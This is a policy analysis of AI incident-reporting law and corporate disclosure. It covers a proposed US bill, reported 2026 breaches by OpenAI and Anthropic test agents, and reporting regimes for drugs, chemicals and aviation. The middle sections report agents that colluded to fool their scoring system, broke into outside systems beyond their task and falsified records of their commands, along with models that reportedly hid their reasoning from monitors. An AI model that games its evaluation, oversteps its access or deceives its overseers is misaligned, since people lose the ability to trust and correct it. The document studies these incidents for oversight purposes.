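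The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports from developers. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. The bill's definition of an incident is broader than the states' because it includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The company in the example might therefore have to report its finding as a loss of control, without first deciding whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. However, the bill does not define loss of control, and the company could argue that it kept control because it could always shut the model down.

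The bill would also treat as large some companies that the states do not. It counts a developer as large if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A company that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would have to send the Under Secretary quarterly summaries about internal use, even though its revenue would be well below the states' threshold.

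Developers could redact published documents for much the same reasons as under state law, and also to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". That last reason could cover much of what a reader would want to know about a model's safeguards. But the developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The state acts only require developers to keep the unredacted text for five years. In Illinois, even the audit report that a developer must send to the state may contain redactions. The federal rule is better for a regulator, who could check whether a company had redacted a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

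One clause comes close to prohibiting selective disclosure. A developer could not knowingly "convey a false impression" about any subject that its transparency report must cover. A report that included only the 17 reassuring results out of 20 might break this rule even if all 17 were accurate. The clause would apply only to the transparency reports that developers publish when they release or substantially change a model, not to the private summaries about internal use. The government would also have to prove that the developer knew the impression was false. The states' ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers more kinds of documents and does not explicitly require proof that the developer knew a statement was misleading.

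Penalties would be heavier than in the states. A violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it continued, so a developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Unlike the state penalties, these would also apply to smaller developers of frontier models.

The bill would replace much of the state system. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover existing laws, because the summary names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the kind of statute it targets. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

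Cal OES and its counterparts would probably stop receiving reports under their own states' laws. State attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports, including the summaries about internal use, and could sue developers that broke the rules. State legislators would have no similar right and would depend on their attorney general, who may belong to another party. The bill does not require attorneys general to tell legislators anything.

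The Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly report, starting by 1 January 2028, with anonymized and combined information about incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive each suspension order, so it would learn of those risks sooner than through the yearly report. If the Secretary learned of such a risk but decided not to issue an order, Congress might learn of the incident only as part of a yearly total.

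## What have AI developers reported, left out or reported late?

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as visiting websites and running programs, as well as answer questions. One agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hundreds of others attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Few laws specified whom OpenAI had to inform or how quickly, so the company made most of those decisions itself.

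### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it supply most of the dates.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| From May | OpenAI's agents use message boards that nobody has authorised |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
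| Late July | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed report, and the research organisation METR an independent assessment |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation |
| 1 October | Hawley's deadline for OpenAI's answers |

MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises METR's findings. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They were trying to fool the system that scored their performance, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. Some also falsified the record of what they were doing. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent appeared at some points to have run a different command from the one it actually ran, though METR called this small-scale.

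Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI then told the public fairly quickly, within 11 days. It later added that the models had also got into accounts at four other online services, where it found no evidence of wider effects. Press accounts of the Senate investigation give no date on which OpenAI told a US government agency.

What OpenAI knew before 20 July is disputed. Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, wrote that there was evidence OpenAI had known the agents were misbehaving and "let the evaluations continue anyway". METR's assessment can't settle this, because its researchers looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, did not review OpenAI's own investigation and did not determine when the company became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's staff may have noticed the message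 boards in May or June, in which case they had weeks of warning, which a regulator would want to know about. Otherwise, their monitoring had failed and they had nothing to report until July.

### OpenAI's redactions

Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the model most responsible for the attack. According to his letter, this model was involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and METR's researchers could not question it. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* notes that OpenAI had described it as an internal research model that it did not intend to release. Developers do not normally publish system cards for unreleased models, so the incident report may remain the fullest public description of this one.

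Hawley sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions and asked for records of how it handles rogue behaviour. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies see enough to judge the risks of its models. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied to both that the company had carried out an extensive investigation and "published a detailed report on what happened", according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The quoted statement doesn't mention the redactions. In the same week OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that would include incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

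A redaction misleads less than a silent omission because readers can see that something is missing. But they can't tell whether OpenAI removed an ordinary trade secret about how it trains its models or withheld what its staff knew in June because it was embarrassing. OpenAI could show which by giving the subcommittee the full text in confidence. Without that text, there is too little evidence to call the report selective disclosure.

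### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its old test and training records for similar behaviour and found an earlier break-in, in which an agent it had asked to research medical spending had retrieved non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the Australian government later gave to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

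| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
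| 17 September | They brief the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator find out |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese talks about the incident at a press conference |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary inquiry |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of messages |

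The Australian government heard nothing about a breach by an OpenAI agent for 83 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August, so it knew for between 29 and 40 of those days. For the rest, it had not noticed what its agent had done. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI found out, because how soon a developer notices a breach depends on how closely it watches its agents.

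The email was fairly complete. OpenAI wrote that its model had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records, personal information or credentials, and it offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. But it sent the email to an address where members of the public report security problems, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours.

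Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the inquiry and gave two explanations. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his testimony that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and looked for technical people to tell. Kwon called the response "not good enough" and said that OpenAI would now notify people even when it had only partial information.

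The second explanation is plausible but doesn't excuse the wait, since OpenAI could have sent the same email to a technical contact in August. OpenAI also could have told a senior politician in person. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by then, though Altman may not have heard about it.

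OpenAI more or less concedes that its disclosure was slow. The evidence that it was also selective is weak. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), a post on a small technology blog, found nothing in OpenAI's published account to support Albanese's allegation that the agent had written files to a government server. But the email to Services Australia had mentioned the test file two weeks earlier. If the blog is right, the public got a less complete account than the agency did, but the government was not misled.

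The Australian government was slow too. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), but his own office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing document for the minister stated that it had no regulatory implications. On the eighth day, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". Officials did not consider the AI Safety Institute until the ninth day, when an adviser pointed out that people would ask when the institute had been told.

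Parliament was informed last. The committee questioned Kwon almost seven weeks before the government released the messages, so its members could not ask him about most of what was in them. On 10 November, the government published the 18 recommendations from its own review of the incident but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Legislators may therefore have to vote on the resulting law without seeing the evidence for it.

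OpenAI shows some signs of reporting faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. In September, OpenAI also announced a timetable for publishing incidents, which one of the minister's staff noticed in the news. It gives OpenAI six business days to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure, and 12 to publish those that need a minor investigation. If the longer period had started on 12 August, the deadline for publishing the Medicare breach would have been 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI sent the email. However, the timetable is voluntary, and OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

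Kwon said OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written to it. If the same is true of many of the others, what they know depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searches its own records. OpenAI says the search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

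### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, so the victims of the earliest breach may have waited more than three months for a public account.

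There is too little evidence to judge whether Anthropic was slow to report its three breaches, because that depends on when it found them. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no breaches of Australian government websites. Anthropic published the three breaches about two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. If it found them in that search, it acted much faster than OpenAI did on the Medicare portal. If its staff had known since April, it was slower. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, so the July account was incomplete, but a company that is still searching will keep finding cases.

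### Did anyone break a reporting rule?

The Hugging Face attack is the strongest case that a developer had a duty to report under California's law, and perhaps that it breached that duty. The attack could count as a critical safety incident because some of the agents had falsified their own records during a test of hacking skill that was not designed to produce deception. If the state's 15-day reporting period began on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August.

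OpenAI could argue that the attack did not materially increase catastrophic risk, though that claim is harder to defend after the agents worked together to attack a real company. The company may also have filed a confidential report on time, but the state's yearly summary is anonymized and may not show whether it did.

The European code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches may not cover a research model that stays inside the company, and the attack came before the European Commission could enforce the rules.

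OpenAI seems to have broken no reporting rule over the Medicare portal because Australia had none. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report from Computertrends, notes that companies in Australia still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. In October the government was still considering whether the break-in itself was illegal. By November, according to Head Topics, the position was that the agent had broken no current law. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't clear OpenAI.

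The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This is less definite than some headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published text contains no reporting rule or start date. Albanese said that national standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how companies must notify the government, and his government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Companies that report on time may get some protection from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a reporting law.

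### Reports of unpublished findings

Two Axios articles in the autumn claimed that the companies know of far more than they have published. Both rest on unnamed sources.

The first report came from Axios in September. According to Mother Jones's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had got around monitors and safeguards. Axios's sources said that most of the results were not public and that the incidents were not known to have caused tangible harm. Mother Jones quotes no reply from either company to Axios. On 16 September, however, OpenAI had published six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior" in which models covered up mistakes, invented data or put files on the open internet without permission, and had promised to report such cases in future. Later that month it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected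 ways with several US government websites. It did not consider these interactions breaches.

OpenAI's six published cases cannot fairly be compared with the tens of thousands of unpublished ones as evidence of selective reporting, because the larger figure covers both companies and is not given as a share of the runs reviewed. OpenAI told Australian officials that it had reviewed billions of runs. If it had found, say, 30,000 incidents in three billion runs, the rate would be one in 100,000, and many of those incidents might be trivial. A regulator would learn more from the rule OpenAI used to pick the six cases than from six more examples. If OpenAI picked the worst it had found, the rest are less alarming, but if it picked the easiest to explain in public, a regulator can infer little about the rest.

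In November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, which relays the article, adds that the models had become difficult and at times impossible to control during tests. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

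OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies quoted, neither company confirmed or denied what the sources said about the models.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science for its article *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of a task. That problem is milder than models deceiving their monitors, but it does make it more believable that the companies have unreleased models they cannot fully control.

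The two dozen sources behind the Axios accounts probably didn't all misunderstand what they saw. But outsiders can't check how many models the sources were describing, how often the deception happened, or whether testers had been trying to provoke it. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask questions, but too little evidence to conclude that either company has withheld something it had to report.

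### What the companies have promised to tell governments

Comparing what developers have promised is more systematic than looking at individual incidents, which can't show how developers behave in general. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, a research organisation.

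The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs itself. Anthropic, for example, scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent on these groups, or 34 per cent overall.

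That was the highest score; the median was 18 per cent and the lowest, Cohere's, was 8 per cent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so a demanding standard only partly explains the low scores.

The table gives five companies' scores on the criteria that matter most here, those on openness. They cover telling the public about their risk assessments and sharing information with governments and other developers.

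| Company | Overall | Telling the public | Sharing with governments and peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 75% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored 25 per cent or less on sharing. Anthropic did well because it promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard. Google DeepMind listed what it would share but was vague about who would receive it. OpenAI said in its framework that it would work with governments but didn't specify what it would tell them. The Medicare delay can't simply be blamed on these gaps, since the criterion concerns dangerous capabilities more than break-ins. But a company with no written plan for informing governments is more likely to send its report to a public inbox.

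Some promises have become weaker. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it had changed this to "we may notify" them. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal oversight bodies with a general phrase. Neither company gave a clear justification. California's law may make this worse, because it penalises large developers that violate their own frameworks, and weaker commitments are harder to violate.

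Stelling and colleagues state most of the grading's limits themselves. They graded only documents, so a company with careful practices but a vague framework would score badly, and one that ignored its promises could score well. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share test results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores are out of date for Anthropic, which replaced its framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length.

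Developers have an answer to the complaint about vague wording. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a fair reason to be vague about when to pause, but a weaker reason to be vague about whom to notify, because telling a government in confidence about a dangerous model helps competitors very little.

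### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, grades what companies do as well as what they promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the institute's July 2026 index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research and company disclosures, but also used questionnaire responses.

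Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and all three companies that received failing grades were among those four. Companies with little to show may have stayed silent, or reviewers may have marked companies down for giving them less material to read. The grades don't show which explanation is right, so a regulator who used them would risk treating a company's silence as proof of poor safety practices.

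Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that open models are a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. Outsiders can test an open model without the developer's permission, so they depend less on what Mistral chooses to report. But they still can't see how the company tested the model before release, or what its staff found but didn't report.

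The reviewers' own views are another reason for caution. Several, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, have warned publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and a panel more sceptical of that risk might have graded more generously. The ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades, at least near the top, since SaferAI also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second using a different method. Lower down, SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, mostly because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments, while the institute's reviewers placed Google DeepMind higher.

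## Which reporting rules have worked in other industries?

Nobody outside an AI company has a full list of the safety tests it has run, so outsiders can seldom measure how much the company leaves out of its reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new drugs, and researchers have used it to count the missing results. Chemical makers, aircraft makers and pilots work under different reporting rules. There is less evidence about these rules, but some of it concerns problems more like those of AI.

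### Drug trials: a complete list of studies

A drug company gives the FDA its plan for each trial of a new drug before the trial starts, including the main measure of success. To win approval, the company must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. Because the FDA already has the plans, the company can't hide a failed trial or switch to a more flattering measure unnoticed.

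*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the published journal articles. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
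| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94 per cent) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51 per cent) to be positive. The drugs still did better than a placebo in the full data, but the articles made the benefit look 32 per cent larger than it was.

The share of unpublished trials ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67 per cent for bupropion, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, so a sceptical doctor couldn't have corrected for reporting bias by discounting every drug equally. Turner and his colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

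The list worked for the FDA, which had the results of all 74 trials when it decided whether to approve the drugs. It helped doctors and patients much less until someone compared the two sets of results.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals also accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47 per cent), up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit half as much as they had the older drugs', and not at all when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved.

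Of the eight trials that journals had not reported accurately, six were never published, including five of the drug vilazodone. The other two appeared in one article, which used a different method of accounting for patients who dropped out and reported a positive combined result. The negative results of the separate trials began on the fifth page of the results section. Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from such an article even if every number in it is correct.

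In the years between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began requiring companies to register trials publicly in advance, and a 2007 law required registration for many trials. Turner and Cipriani's group think these changes probably played a major role, but they note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. The government has enforced the 2007 law so weakly that more than $5 billion in fines has gone uncollected. The evidence is therefore stronger for the FDA's own list than for the public registry.

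One objection is that companies might run fewer trials if they had to disclose the failures. The antidepressant figures show no sign of this. The older drugs had about six trials and 1,050 patients each, and the newer ones had between seven and eight trials and 3,440 patients each. This evidence is weak because it covers only four newer drugs and some of the trials began before the 2007 law. More importantly, drug companies need trials to sell a drug, so they can't respond to the rule by testing less. No federal law makes AI developers in the United States run particular tests before release, so they usually can test less.

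### Chemicals: a duty to report substantial risk

Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The company itself decides whether a finding qualifies, rather than relying on a list. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the provision responded to a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as a rare liver cancer among workers exposed to vinyl chloride.

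By 1991, EPA's enforcement cases had shown that some companies were reading their duty to report too narrowly. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that they were weighing worrying results against the rest of the evidence and wrongly discounting them. EPA wanted companies to consider reporting serious effects, such as tumours in an animal study, without first weighing them this way, even if the chemical was still in the laboratory and the company believed nobody was exposed to it.

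Some companies replied that the penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The law allowed up to $25,000 for each day a report was late, so one study that a company had left in a drawer for a year could in theory cost over $9 million. EPA therefore offered fixed terms to companies that audited their own records:

- $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in humans.
- $6,000 for any other study.
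- A limit of $1 million per company, however many studies it sent.

The notice at first required companies to accept that each late study was a violation, but EPA later let them pay without admitting a violation. EPA kept the right to seek ordinary penalties for anything they should have sent but didn't.

EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a 2009 paper on the cost of the duty, records that 123 companies took part in the amnesty programme and that EPA received about 10,500 submissions as a result. EPA received 16,063 submissions in total from 1977 to June 2005, including these, so the amnesty produced nearly twice as many as the ordinary duty did in 28 years.

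This is strong evidence that large penalties in the law had not made companies report, but weaker evidence that companies had hidden 10,500 dangers. Once a company had sent 167 animal studies, it had reached the $1 million limit, so it could add every doubtful study in its files without paying more.

EPA's figures suggest that the regulator could afford to receive the reports that such a broad duty would produce, although critics expect trivial ones to overwhelm it. EPA estimated that its staff needed 4 to 13 hours to process and screen each report, at a total cost of no more than about $650,000 a year. Companies spent about 51 hours on each new report and $2.1 million a year altogether.

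It is harder to show that the reports led to action. EPA passed them to other agencies and published those that weren't confidential, and many companies told EPA that they had changed labels, warned workers or stopped production because of their findings. But screening a report involves much less than assessing a risk. The GAO report *EPA's Chemical Testing Program* found in 1991 that, in a separate testing programme, EPA had judged three chemicals harmful, including one that affected an estimated 839,000 workers, but had still not regulated them.

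Companies could also keep the public from seeing much of what they submitted. In 2005, GAO reported that companies claimed confidentiality for much of their data and that EPA lacked the resources to challenge large numbers of claims. A regulator that relies on companies to identify their own confidential data needs enough staff to challenge those claims.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont began using the chemical PFOA in 1951 to make Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it obtained blood results from pregnant workers and their babies, which were the first direct evidence in humans that PFOA passes from mother to fetus. The EPA first saw the results in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, sent the agency copies.

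DuPont had two good opportunities to hand them over before then. It took part in the 1991 audit programme, and in 1997 EPA asked it directly for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. According to EPA's memo on the case, DuPont's answer included some toxicity data but not the human results. This is nearly a pure case of selective disclosure, because EPA received a reply and had no reason to suspect that the most important part was missing.

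EPA filed a complaint in 2004, and the two sides settled the following year. The memo shows how far the penalty for the 1981 data alone depended on what a judge would accept:

| Assumption | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The maximum for each day from June 1981 to March 2001 | $183.8 million |
| The maximum for each day, but only within five years of the complaint | $16.6 million |
| The whole period, if the silence had not "directly disrupted" EPA's work | $6.1 million |

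DuPont paid $10.25 million for all eight alleged violations and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on research and school chemistry projects. It did not admit liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. The fine was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but it was less than 6 per cent of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 data.

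The amnesty had also made one part of the case harder to prove. DuPont had known since the 1980s that PFOA in some homes' tap water exceeded the company's own safety guideline. DuPont argued that EPA had waived penalties for unreported contamination as part of the audit programme, and the judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. EPA agreed to calculate its penalty for the tap water only up to 1996. Regulators who offer an amnesty need to specify exactly which failures to report it covers.

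The case probably encouraged other companies to report. EPA received an average of 390 new reports a year in fiscal years 2006 to 2008, about twice the earlier average for reports made outside the audit programme. It attributed the increase partly to publicity about enforcement. It is less clear that the case deterred DuPont, which later paid $3.3 million to settle another case over unreported chemical risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

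Two features of the chemical rule would suit AI. It covers research, so a developer under a similar law would have to report a finding even if the model had never left the company. It also requires only that the evidence reasonably support a conclusion of risk. In the earlier example of a model that alters its logs, this standard would make it harder for the company to argue that catastrophic risk had not "materially increased".

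Several AI laws are new, and developers hold years of test records that nobody has searched for incidents. A regulator could also set up an audit programme that offers low, fixed penalties to companies that search these records by a certain date. But DuPont's case shows the risk of relying on a company's own search, so the regulator should inspect a sample of the records itself.

### Aircraft: a duty to disclose safety-critical design

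Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a wrong reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not explained MCAS in its manuals for pilots.

At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, a separate group decided how much training pilots needed to move from older 737s to the MAX. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required it. The group understood that MCAS, the MAX's automatic flight-control software, would operate only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing then extended it to low speeds.

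Two Boeing pilots whose job included dealing with the training group realised this in November 2016 but did not tell the group. Its July 2017 report left out MCAS and required no simulator training. Boeing accepted this account in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, which had charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022, and prosecutors charged no other individual.

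The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about Boeing's change, but that key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. A company can thus tell some of a regulator's staff about a change and still keep it from the officials whose decisions depend on it.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. They must also report any failure they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results, and any new information that would materially alter what they have already submitted. Before the FAA delegates certain safety findings to a manufacturer's staff,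 it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The usual objection to such a duty is that it encourages defensive secrecy. If disclosure can lead to expensive training or a prosecution, staff may write less down or describe a system as something more ordinary. Boeing's records support the second concern. In 2013, employees discussed how presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact", and suggested describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. The 2020 act deals with relabelling fairly well, because the duty depends on what a system does, not on what the manufacturer calls it.

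The disclosure rule does less about things that nobody writes down. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had removed it at the factory and refitted it without its bolts. Boeing could find no record of the work. The following month, a group of experts set up under the 2020 act reported that some Boeing employees doubted they could raise safety concerns without retaliation. These are failures of manufacturing and culture, so they don't show that the rule has failed. Nobody has a complete record of what manufacturers know to compare with what they have told the FAA, so the rule has had no test as good as the one for antidepressants.

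A similar AI rule could list functions that developers must always disclose, such as a model's ability to act without approval, change its own training or switch off monitoring. The duty to update would matter even more for AI because developers often keep training a model after testing it. A regulator would also have to get the information to the right office. The need-to-know limits in California and Illinois protect secrets, but officials could repeat the FAA's mistake if they define that need too narrowly.

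### Aviation: protection for people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach a few weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. They told their company, which warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, began receiving the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns.

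A pilot who breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days will normally escape a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection excludes:

- deliberate violations
- crimes and accidents
- cases that show the pilot is not competent or qualified
- anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Many airlines also run their own programmes, in which a committee from the company, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report. The programmes exclude crimes, alcohol and drug use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

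NASA has received more than two million reports, so the protection clearly encourages people to report. It is much harder to establish whether the protection prevents accidents. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because some people are much more likely to report than others.

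Protection from the regulator isn't enough if employers can still punish people who report problems. In 2008 the reporting programme for American Airlines' pilots lapsed after the company and the union failed to agree on protection from discipline.

Critics worry most about leniency, and a case at Southwest Airlines shows why. In March 2007 the airline told the FAA, through a separate programme for companies, that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for fuselage cracks. A company that discloses a violation through this programme can avoid a fine, but it must stop the violation immediately. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure while Southwest kept flying the aircraft, which made more than 1,400 more flights before they were inspected. The FAA sought a $10.2 million penalty only after two of its inspectors complained to Congress, and later settled for $7.5 million.

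The airline programmes for employees had a milder version of the problem. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found in 2009 that vague FAA guidance had left them open to abuse as an amnesty, and that the FAA made little use of the reports to find national trends. Both cases show that someone has to check that the conditions for immunity are met, but neither is a good argument against immunity for honest mistakes.

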